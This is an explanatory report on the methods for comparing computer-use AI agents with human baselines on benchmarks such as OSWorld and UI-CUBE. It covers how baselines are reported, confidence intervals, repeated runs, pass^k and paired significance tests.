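Xie and colleagues emphasise that the human scores were consistent across five broad groups of tasks, ranging from 70.5% to 75.0%. Scores for single applications varied much more, from 46.7% in Thunderbird to 80.9% in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress.

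The students' scores also varied with the time a task took. The table shows the published percentages and the numbers of tasks they imply.

| Time the person took | Tasks | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 90 | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 120 | 81.08% |
| Over 3 minutes | 115 | 57 | 49.57% |

Of the 102 failures, 58 were on tasks that took more than three minutes. The length of the tasks may not have caused those failures, because a student lost in an unfamiliar program would take longer and also be more likely to fail.

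The 2024 paper mentions careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying and pasting or editing many spreadsheet cells, and says people struggled with tasks suited to typed commands, such as force-closing a program. It doesn't analyse why the students failed. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of causes, including ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and poor motivation.

An ambiguous instruction can mislead a competent person. One OSWorld task asks the user to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was too ambiguous to be fair. They also found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to consider an instruction hopelessly unclear. Experienced users would therefore probably lose fewer points to ambiguity than the students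 did.

Epoch AI infers from the human score that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. This inference is unreliable, because a student could have passed an ambiguous task by guessing what the instruction meant.

The human study also served as a test of the benchmark, and Xie and colleagues fixed faulty tasks while collecting the results. They don't say whether students repeated those tasks after the fixes, so some of the 102 failures may come from faults fixed before the benchmark was published.

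### No new baseline for the repaired tasks

XLANG Lab apparently never retested people on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld on which agents now compete. When it released the repaired version in July 2025, it quoted a human score of about 72% "from our original study". It divided the best agent's score on the repaired tasks, 60.76%, by that figure and concluded that agents had reached 84.4% of human capability. In June 2026, the project page of Xie and colleagues still showed a human score of 72.36% alongside the repaired benchmark.

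The students and today's agents therefore took different versions of the test. XLANG Lab says its update mainly changed the evaluators, but Epoch AI reports that the update affected most task instructions and that about 10% of them have changed since then. Many of the repairs made evaluators accept correct work they had previously rejected, which would raise people's scores as well as agents'.

Whether agents have overtaken people depends partly on the size of that rise. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% is equivalent to about 308 of the 369 tasks, 41 more than the students got right. The students would match that score if the repairs turned 41 of their 102 failures into passes. To match the 90.2% at the top of the leaderboard in August 2026, they would need about 66 more passes. The published results don't show how many failures the repairs would reverse.

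Leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks matters much less. On the remaining 361 tasks, the human score would be between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how many of the eight the students got right.

### UI-CUBE: simple and complex tasks

UI-CUBE shows how much the gap can depend on task difficulty. UiPath, which sells office automation software, built the benchmark's 226 tasks. Most of the 136 simple tasks involve a single kind of control, such as a date picker or a searchable list. The 90 complex tasks include collecting data from several pages and working in imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and other business systems.

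| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished by people | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| Tasks finished by five agents | 66.7% to 84.8% | 9.5% to 19.4% |
| Average steps by people | 5.6 | 41.4 |
| Agents' steps as a multiple of people's | 1.5 to 3.3 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

The best agent, UiPath's own system running on GPT-5, finished 87% as many simple tasks as people did but only 32% as many complex ones. The agents tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

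The agents' scores in the table are averages over three screen resolutions, and the scores differ widely between resolutions. On simple tasks, the best agent scored 94.1% at 1024×768 pixels, within four points of people, but 69.1% at 4K, 29 points behind them. Cristescu and colleagues don't state which resolution people used, so the table can't show how people and agents compare at the same resolution.

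Besides the JSON answers and the unfamiliar software, they say people failed complex tasks because the instructions were complicated and some tasks needed more than 150 steps. A single mistake was enough to fail the whole task.

A trained clerk would know the software, and an agent can write valid JSON and reread long instructions without getting tired, so either could score above 61.2%. This suggests that 61.2% is not a realistic ceiling for current AI systems in business settings, although Cristescu and colleagues call it one.

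The 61.2% also depends on how the tasks are grouped, because it is the plain average of seven groups' scores, and a group of 8 tasks counts as much as a group of 42. One group uses a Kanban board, a tool for tracking work, on which people scored 100% in about four steps per task. The paper lists those tasks as complex in one place and simple in another. Without them, people finished about 54% of the complex tasks.

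The agents' percentages on complex tasks also fit a total of 67 tasks much better than 90, so people and agents may not have attempted the same set. Neither problem is large enough to close the gap of about 40 points, but its exact size can't be calculated without the task-by-task results.

### What a baseline should report

Reporting standards for human baselines already exist in other areas of AI testing. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. The report should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

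The table shows how the two computer-use studies describe their human baselines, using a similar list with some added items that matter for computer use.

| What a reader needs to know | OSWorld (2024) | UI-CUBE (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not stated | Not stated |
| Background | Computer science students | Not stated |
| Experience with the software | None | None |
| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated |
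| Pay | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts per task | Not stated, probably one | Not stated |
| Way of working | Not stated | By hand, in the web interface |
| Scoring | Correct or incorrect, judge not stated | Apparently the same strict checks as for agents |

Such omissions are common. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit for participants and one stated the screen resolution.

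### What is known about people on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes how long its tasks take people and how XLANG Lab checked that people could solve them, but neither is a human success rate. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and XLANG Lab estimates that 69.6% of tasks take more than an hour.

Two people completed each task before its release, which is good evidence that a person can finish every task in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that people would score 100%. A failed attempt lowers the score in a baseline, while in a solvability check it can lead to a change in the task. The checkers were also there to find faults in the task rather than to complete it correctly on the first try.

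Claude Opus 5's score of 44.33% is about 56 points short of finishing every task, but its distance from a typical professional is unknown. The gap would be about 46 points if professionals finished 90% of the tasks in one attempt, and about 16 points if they finished 60%. Both completion rates are plausible, since people finished 82.62% of the whole tasks in OS-Marathon and 61.2% of the complex tasks in UI-CUBE.

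A proper baseline would take a lot of time. One person attempting all 108 tasks at the median time of 1.6 hours would need about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. Testers could instead give each person a few tasks, but they would need more people and would have to make sure the strongest didn't all get the easiest tasks.

### Scoring people on progress and steps

An agent's progress score can show the gap with people only if people have a progress score too. Without a human score, readers tend to compare the agent with 100%, even though people also miss checkpoints.

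Suppose a person and an agent each attempt ten tasks. The person finishes seven and the agent finishes four, and each passes three-fifths of the checkpoints on every task they fail.

| | Person | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Progress score | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Progress score, if people are assumed to score 100% | 100% | 76% | 24 points |

Assuming a perfect person doubles the gap in progress. The distortion would be larger for a benchmark on which people often fail.

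Step counts need the same care. UI-CUBE's counts come from people doing the tasks for the first time, so they include wrong turns that the short paths of Abhyankar and colleagues leave out.

Testers should also report people's step counts separately for successes and failures, because someone who gives up after three clicks lowers the average without having worked efficiently.

Step accuracy also needs a human baseline. In OSWorld-Pro, 78.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's steps advanced a subgoal, but the remaining 21 points don't measure its gap with people, because people also open the wrong menu and wait for pages to load. To measure the gap, annotators would have to apply the same four questions to recordings of people doing the tasks.

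### What "above the human baseline" means

An agent that scores above the human baseline has passed more of the evaluator's checks than the people in the study did. Whether that means it is better at using a computer depends partly on why those people failed.

Some checks contain requirements that the instructions don't mention. One OSWorld task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the evaluator also requires a pick-up and return time of noon. A person who chose 9 a.m. would follow the instruction and still fail. Epoch AI found serious errors of various kinds in about 10% of OSWorld tasks, even after the repairs.

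Faulty checks can change who appears to be ahead. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, 10 have checks that enforce an unstated requirement like the noon pick-up. A person completes 80 of the 90 sound tasks and happens to satisfy 2 of the 10 faulty checks, for a score of 82%. An agent completes 78 of the sound tasks and satisfies 8 of the faulty checks, for a score of 86%. It may satisfy more of the faulty checks because its default choices match those of the task's author. The agent is four points above the human baseline, although the person completed more of the sound tasks.

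Guessing what an unclear request means is still a useful skill, but it is different from finding the right menu in a spreadsheet program, and one overall score can't show which skill put the agent ahead.

Unfamiliar software also limits the claim. If a student fails a task in the image editor GIMP because they have never opened it, their failure shows how hard GIMP is for a beginner. An agent that beats the student may still perform much worse than someone who edits images for a living.

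An accurate comparison would include who was tested, when, and which version of the tasks each score comes from. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld tasks, while computer science students who were new to the software scored 72.36% on the original tasks in 2024.

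## Confidence intervals and repeated runs

The students' 72.36% and Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld would both change if testers repeated the measurements, for three reasons:

- **The choice of tasks.** A benchmark is a small selection of the things people do on computers, and a different selection would be easier or harder.
- **The randomness of each run.** An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even though the task hasn't changed.
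- **The choice of people.** Other students would have passed other tasks.

A confidence interval puts a size on this variation, but it covers only the sources that go into the calculation.

### An interval for a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If an agent finishes a share *S* of *N* tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

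$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

and the 95% interval is *S* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The normal-approximation formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly for scores near zero, which many computer-use agents get. Qwen 3.7-Plus finished 3 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, and the formula gives a range from −0.3% to 5.9%. For an agent that finished no tasks, the range is 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that the agent could never finish one.

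The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, using the standard error that the true rate would produce. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

$$\frac{S + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

Claude Opus 4.8's best result on OSWorld 2.0 is about 22 of 108 tasks, or 20.4%. The calculation goes like this:

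1. The first two terms on top are 0.2037 + 0.0178 = 0.2215.
2. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × 0.0398 = 0.0780.
3. The bottom is 1.0356.
4. The lower end is (0.2215 − 0.0780) / 1.0356 = 13.9%, and the upper end is (0.2215 + 0.0780) / 1.0356 = 28.9%.

The students completed 267 of 369 tasks, or 72.4%, and the same steps give a range of 67.6% to 76.7%. Qwen's range becomes 0.9% to 7.9%, and an agent that completed none of 100 tasks would get 0% to 3.7%.

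The students' interval is 9 points wide and the agent's is 15. The students' is narrower mainly because OSWorld has more tasks. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the agent's interval would take about 430 tasks instead of 108.

The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* weren't drawn at random. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who looked for ideas in tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The interval therefore describes how much the score might change if the same group wrote another 108 tasks in the same way. It doesn't cover kinds of work that the group never considered.

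### Which runs count

The interval depends on *N*, which isn't always the number of tasks in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's published score is 20.6%, but on 108 tasks, 22 successes would give 20.4% and 23 would give 21.3%. The nearest total that fits is 107, with 22 successes, so one task may lack a result. Claude Opus 4.7's 18.2% doesn't fit any total from 100 to 108, so it could be an average of several runs.

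Runs can go missing because they crash. Suppose that an agent finishes 22 of 108 tasks and that four other runs stop because the virtual machine failed. The score depends on what the testers do with those four:

| Treatment of the four crashed runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 22 of 108, or 20.4% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 104, or 21.2% |
| Run them again | Between 22 and 26 of 108, or 20.4% to 24.1% |

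Repeating a crashed run is fair if the crash had nothing to do with the agent, but sometimes the agent is responsible. In one run on *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. If the machine had then frozen, leaving out the run would have hidden the agent's mistake. Long tasks also give a machine more time to fail, so dropping crashed runs may remove more of the hard tasks and raise the score.

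Missing results can also be filled in with older ones. Zhu and colleagues let agents practise before the test, and where a task had no completed result after practice, they kept the agent's score from before it. Their success rates of 37.80% and 42.68% correspond to 31 and 35 of 82 tasks, an improvement of four tasks.

Small differences between scores can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks at its maximum reasoning setting. Steel.dev, a site that collects published benchmark scores, also lists a run at the medium setting, with 9.3%. These scores are 9 and 10 tasks out of 108, and their Wilson intervals, 4.4% to 15.1% and 5.1% to 16.2%, are almost the same, so the difference is not good evidence that less reasoning helps. If one failure at the maximum setting was caused by a crash, rerunning that task could have removed the difference. The progress score was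 higher at the maximum setting, at 41.5% compared with 33.9% at medium.

A published success rate should therefore come with the number of passes, the number of tasks, and the rule for crashed runs.

### Resampling the tasks for a progress score

The Wilson interval is for results that are either a pass or a failure. A progress score averages fractions, and a common way to get its interval is the bootstrap, which uses the measured tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks:

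1. List the agent's progress on each of the *N* tasks.
2. Draw *N* tasks from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the progress of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

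In the previous section's invented comparison, an agent finished four of ten tasks and passed three-fifths of the checkpoints on each of the other six, for a progress score of 76%. The number of finished tasks varies between redrawn sets, and each extra one raises the average by four points. Without the extremes, the sets have between one and seven finished tasks, so the interval is 64% to 88%. The person's progress score of 88% is at the top of that interval, so ten tasks are too few to establish much about the gap between them.

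Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many tasks, because a formula based on the spread of the scores gives nearly the same answer. Even with these ten tasks, the formula gives 63% to 89%. The bootstrap is more useful for scores without a simple formula, such as UI-CUBE's average of seven group averages or an agent's score as a percentage of the human score.

If an agent attempted each task several times, step 2 should draw whole tasks with all their runs. Drawing single runs would treat ten attempts at one task as ten different tasks and make the interval too narrow.

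The bootstrap requires the result for every task, which many publications leave out, but headline scores are enough to put rough limits on the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and averaged 43.1% on the rest, for a progress score of 54.8%. If it had reached exactly 43.1% on every unfinished task, the margin would be at its lower limit, about 4 points either way. If its unfinished tasks were all close to either 0% or 100%, the margin would be at its upper limit, about 9 points.

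Applying the pass-or-fail formula to a progress score also gives a margin of nine points, but this mistake tends to make intervals too wide. Miller found it in the technical report on Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, which used the formula for fractional scores.

### Steps from the same task are not independent

The usual mistake with step accuracy is to treat every step as independent, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Sol, took about 60 steps per task on the 305 tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*, or about 18,300 in all, and 77.7% of its scored steps advanced a subgoal. Treating those steps as independent gives a margin of error of only 0.6 points.

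Steps in the same run share a task and a set of applications, and bad steps tend to cluster. MiniMax M3 spent an average of 64.3 steps on each feasible subgoal that it failed to complete. A tester learns little more from those 64 steps than that the agent got stuck once.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each task has *m* steps, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two steps from the same task, the design effect is

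$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

A correlation of 0 means that steps from the same task are no more alike than steps from different tasks, and a correlation of 1 means that every step in a task has the same result. With 60 steps per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9. The 18,300 steps therefore contain about as much information as 18,300 / 6.9 ≈ 2,650 independent steps.

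| Correlation within a task | Design effect | Equivalent independent steps | Margin around 77.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18,300 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 4,630 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2,650 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 18.7 | 980 | ±2.6 points |
| 1 | 60 | 305 | ±4.7 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol's step accuracy is 1.2 points higher than Luna's. That lead looks larger than the noise if steps are independent, but it is well within the noise if the correlation between steps is 0.1.

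The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that all runs have the same length. The runs that people labelled for *OSWorld-Pro* ranged from 5 to 149 steps. Unequal run lengths increase the design effect, because a few long runs supply a large share of the steps. If Luna's runs varied as much in length as the labelled ones, the 2,650 would fall to about 2,000.

A tester who has the individual results doesn't need to guess the correlation. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which measures it from the data:

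$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t} d_t^{\,2}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of steps. To get *d<sub>t</sub>*, the tester subtracts the average over all steps from the result of each step in task *t* and adds up the differences. The sum is far from zero if most of the task's steps are better than average or most are worse. If good and bad steps are mixed, the differences largely cancel out.

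Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. When Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A design effect of 6.9 would multiply a standard error by about 2.6. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors from a table of individual results.

Human results can have the same problem if each person does many tasks, because a skilled person raises the score on all of them. The interval of 67.6% to 76.7% for OSWorld's students is calculated as if the 369 results were independent, and Xie and colleagues don't say how many students took part. If 12 students each did about 31 tasks, and results from the same student had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.5 and the interval would widen to between 64.7% and 78.9%.

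With only a few participants, even this correction is unreliable. Five people did the OS-Marathon tasks, and one person supplied most of ComponentBench's human reference. Adding another person could change either baseline, and the data can't show by how much.

### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so in theory two runs would be identical.

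In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times in each of 12 set-ups, for 60,000 runs. Within each set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The scores varied about as much at temperature 0, because the computers that run the models round numbers and group requests slightly differently each time.

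Small differences between runs can grow until they change the result. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens while planning a change to Django, a tool for building websites. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in only one file and put its change in the wrong place. The "check" run searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

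The screen's appearance is another source of variation for computer-use agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated OSWorld tasks in environments with cosmetic differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, while Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Agent S3, an open-source agent, attempted each task ten times with GPT-5. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so its results differed from run to run on about 42% of them.

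### What more runs can and cannot reduce

Suppose testers run each of *N* tasks *K* times and average the results. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the agent's true pass rate on task *i*, the share it would pass in an unlimited number of runs. Miller splits the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

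Var(*x*) measures how much the true pass rates differ between tasks. The other term, the average of *σ<sub>i</sub>*² = *x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*), measures the randomness of single runs. This randomness is largest for tasks that the agent passes half the time, and zero for tasks that it always passes or always fails. Running each task more times shrinks only this term.

Agent S3's results show roughly how much that helps. Assume that it always passes 36% of the tasks, never passes 22%, and passes each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate would be 57%, close to the 57.6% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured in a separate set of three runs per task. On 369 tasks, the margin would be:

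| Runs per task | Margin around 57% |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.1 points |
| 3 | ±4.3 points |
| 10 | ±4.0 points |
| Unlimited | ±3.8 points |

Three runs give more than half of the narrowing that repeated runs can provide, and ten give most of it. Narrowing the interval much further requires more tasks. Three runs of 369 tasks take the same amount of computing as one run of 1,107 tasks, but the larger set would have a margin of ±2.9 points instead of ±4.3.

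Repeating runs can't correct errors that are the same every time. If an evaluator rejects a correct answer, it will reject it in every run, so the average will be more precise but still wrong.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against it, because an agent may then always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. The randomness becomes a fixed difference between tasks, which more runs can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance a tester could reach.

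Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness can change an agent's ability, and the tester then measures a somewhat different agent from the one people use. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models, the average success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 32.9% to 29.3%, while that of UI-TARS-1.5 rose from 25.3% to 29.0%.

The cost of repeated runs discourages testers. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best set-up on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so running all 108 tasks would cost about $7,800 once and $78,000 ten times. XLANG Lab analysed how agents behave using a single run per model, and it presents the analysis as a description rather than an explanation of why some models do better.

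Detecting a smaller difference between agents takes more runs. For coding agents with typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference in most cases, while a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers are for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

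Detecting small differences can take even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents repeatedly on a single task. About 21 runs of each version were enough to detect a model upgrade, but telling different agents apart on the same model would take 39 to 113. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates how many times testers would have to repeat the whole process of automatically improving an agent to tell two improvement methods apart. They would need 33 to 181 repetitions per method for a gap of 1.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and 2 to 6 for a gap of 6.6 points.

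### Succeeding every time

Averaging many runs gives a better estimate of the success rate, but it hides how consistent the agent is. Suppose that agent A always passes the same 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40, while agent B passes each task 60% of the time. Both have a success rate of 60%. A user can learn which tasks to give agent A, but has to check everything that agent B does.

Agents A and B differ on pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass^3 is 60% for agent A and 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22%, for agent B.

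Testers estimate it from repeated runs. If an agent attempts each of *N* tasks *m* times and passes task *i* in *c<sub>i</sub>* of them, then

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to choose *k* of the *m* runs, and the top counts the choices in which every run passed. If an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only passes, so the task contributes 56/120, or about 47%, to pass^3. A similar measure, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. With *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

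Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report results for three agents that attempted each OSWorld task three times. The last column shows what pass^3 would be if an agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Agent | One run succeeds | All three runs succeed | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
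| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three agents are much closer to agent A than to agent B. Sonnet 4.6's score drops 9 points when all three runs must succeed, so its results were mixed on between 13.5% and 27% of tasks. The lower figure applies if it passed each of those tasks twice, and the higher if it passed each once.

Sonnet 4.6's 70.2% is close to the students' 72.36%. Its 61.2% is about 11 points lower, but comparing that score with theirs would be unfair because the agent had to succeed three times and the students probably had one attempt each.

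Some of the inconsistency comes from ambiguous instructions, which an agent may interpret differently on each run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the evaluator checks, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi.

Part of the remaining variation comes from the agent's choice of method. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent a plan drawn from its own earlier runs and revised the plan once. With the clearer instructions, this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet, which often solves tasks with code, made changes that their feedback system missed.

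### Do people succeed every time?

The reliability study repeated only the agents' runs, and none of the human baselines in the previous section includes a pass^k for people. ComponentBench comes closest, because one person did each task twice, but Guan and colleagues kept only the shorter recording. So these studies can't show whether people are more consistent than agents on the same tasks.

Variation between repeated attempts would be harder to measure for people than for agents. An agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, but a person who has just found a hidden menu will find it faster the second time. Testers could wait several weeks between attempts, or change the names and amounts in a task while keeping the work the same. They would also need the same person to make every attempt at a task. If three people each try a task once and two succeed, the failure may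 show only that one of them didn't know the software, and each of the three might get the same result every time.

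## Testing whether agent and person differ

An agent's score and people's scores both vary by chance, so a gap between them may be due to chance. A significance test estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap that large. The right test depends on the measure and on whether the agent and the people attempted the same tasks.

### Comparing two success rates

Suppose an agent finishes 277 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, or 75.1%. The students finished 267, or 72.4%, so the agent leads by 2.7 points. If only the totals are available, the standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of both scores:

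$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{S_A(1-S_A)}{N} + \frac{S_H(1-S_H)}{N}}$$

Here *S<sub>A</sub>* is the agent's success rate and *S<sub>H</sub>* is people's. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from −3.6 to +9.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the totals don't show that the agent is better.

The p-value is 0.40. This is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the agent and the students were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

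This is an unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks. Miller recommends a paired test when both sides attempted the same tasks, because tasks that are hard for one side are often hard for the other. A paired test doesn't quite fit the real OSWorld scores, since the students attempted the original tasks and today's agents attempt the repaired ones.

### McNemar's test

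McNemar's test is the usual paired test for pass-or-fail results. It ignores tasks that both sides finished or both failed, because those tasks don't favour either side. If only the agent finished *b* tasks and only people finished *c* tasks, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the agent and the people were equally good, each task on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* would be about equal. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. Many publications report the square of *z*, written χ².

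The same totals can give different results. The table shows two invented ways in which an agent could finish 277 tasks and people 267.

| | Low overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both finish | 210 | 260 |
| Only the agent finishes | 67 | 17 |
| Only people finish | 57 | 7 |
| Neither finishes | 35 | 85 |
| *z* | 0.90 | 2.04 |
| p-value | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −3.2 to +8.6 points | +0.1 to +5.3 points |

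The agent leads by ten tasks in both cases. With low overlap, the results differ on 124 tasks, and a split of 67 to 57 could easily be chance. With high overlap, they differ on only 24, and a split of 17 to 7 is much less likely to be chance.

A few tasks can be enough for a significant result. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compared ways of showing an agent how to do a job on 43 tasks. One format won six tasks against the baseline and lost none. If each of those six tasks were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 0.031. That probability would be the same for six wins and no losses on 4,300 tasks. Five wins and no losses would have given 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

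With so few tasks, the version of the test matters. The formula for *z* is an approximation, while the exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities. In the high-overlap case, the exact p-value is 0.064, which isn't significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact test is too cautious, with an average false positive rate of about 2% instead of the intended 5% across 9,595 scenarios without a real difference. It therefore misses more real differences.

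They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it gives a p-value of 0.043 here. The Python library *evalci* uses the exact test when the agent and person have different outcomes on fewer than 25 tasks, so it would report 0.064. Testers should choose the version before they see the results.

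### What the overlap means for dividing work

If there is low overlap between the tasks the agent finishes and those the people finish, at least one of them finishes 334 of the 369 tasks (90.5%). If the overlap is high, that number falls to 284 (77.0%), barely more than the agent finishes alone.

An employer could reach 90.5% only by knowing in advance who would finish each task. A more realistic approach is to let the agent try first and give its 92 failures to a person. The person would finish 57 of them (62%) if overlap is low but only 7 (8%) if it is high, in which case redoing the agent's failures would mostly waste time.

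The tasks where the results differ may also have a pattern. If most of the 57 tasks that only people finished involve the image editor, the employer can send image editing to people from the start.

Some of the differences are due to luck, however. Based on the repeated runs that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared with paired tests, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would disagree on roughly 33 to 66 of 369 tasks. An agent and a person who disagreed on only 24 tasks would be more alike than two runs of the same agent, so low overlap is probably more realistic. Because results vary between runs, the agent might also finish some of the 57 tasks on a second try.

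### Tests for progress scores

For a progress score, the tester subtracts the person's progress from the agent's on each task. There are two common ways to test these differences.

Wilcoxon's signed-rank test uses their order:

1. Drop the tasks where the difference is zero.
2. Rank the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the tasks where the agent did better.

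If neither side tends to do better, the sum should be about half the total of all ranks.

The paired bootstrap uses the average difference, the gap between the agent's and the person's progress scores. The tester redraws tasks at random, as for a single score, but keeps the agent's and the person's results for each task together. In tests of email agents, *Lost in the Request* (2026) first averaged three runs of each task, then redrew the tasks 10,000 times.

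The two methods can give different results. For example, an agent might trail a person by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 points on eleven tasks but lead by 90 points on a twelfth, which makes its progress score 2 points higher. Wilcoxon's test favours the person, with a p-value of 0.03, because the agent did worse on eleven of the twelve tasks. The bootstrap interval runs from about −7 to +19 points, so it is unclear who does better on average. A study can use the bootstrap to support a claim about the gap between progress scores and Wilcoxon's test to support a claim about who usually does better.

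### When several people attempt the tasks

If six people each attempt 84 tasks, the tester has 504 results, but they aren't independent. A mixed model allows for this by estimating how hard each task is and how skilled each person is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \beta x + u_{\text{task}} + v_{\text{person}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *μ* is a baseline, and *x* is 1 for the agent and 0 for a person. The terms *u* and *v* adjust for the task and the person, and *β* measures the agent's advantage. Researchers often report *e<sup>β</sup>*, the odds ratio, which is 1 if the agent and people perform equally well. The model also works if each person attempts only some of the tasks, as long as the tasks overlap enough to distinguish a person's skill from the easiness of the tasks they attempted.

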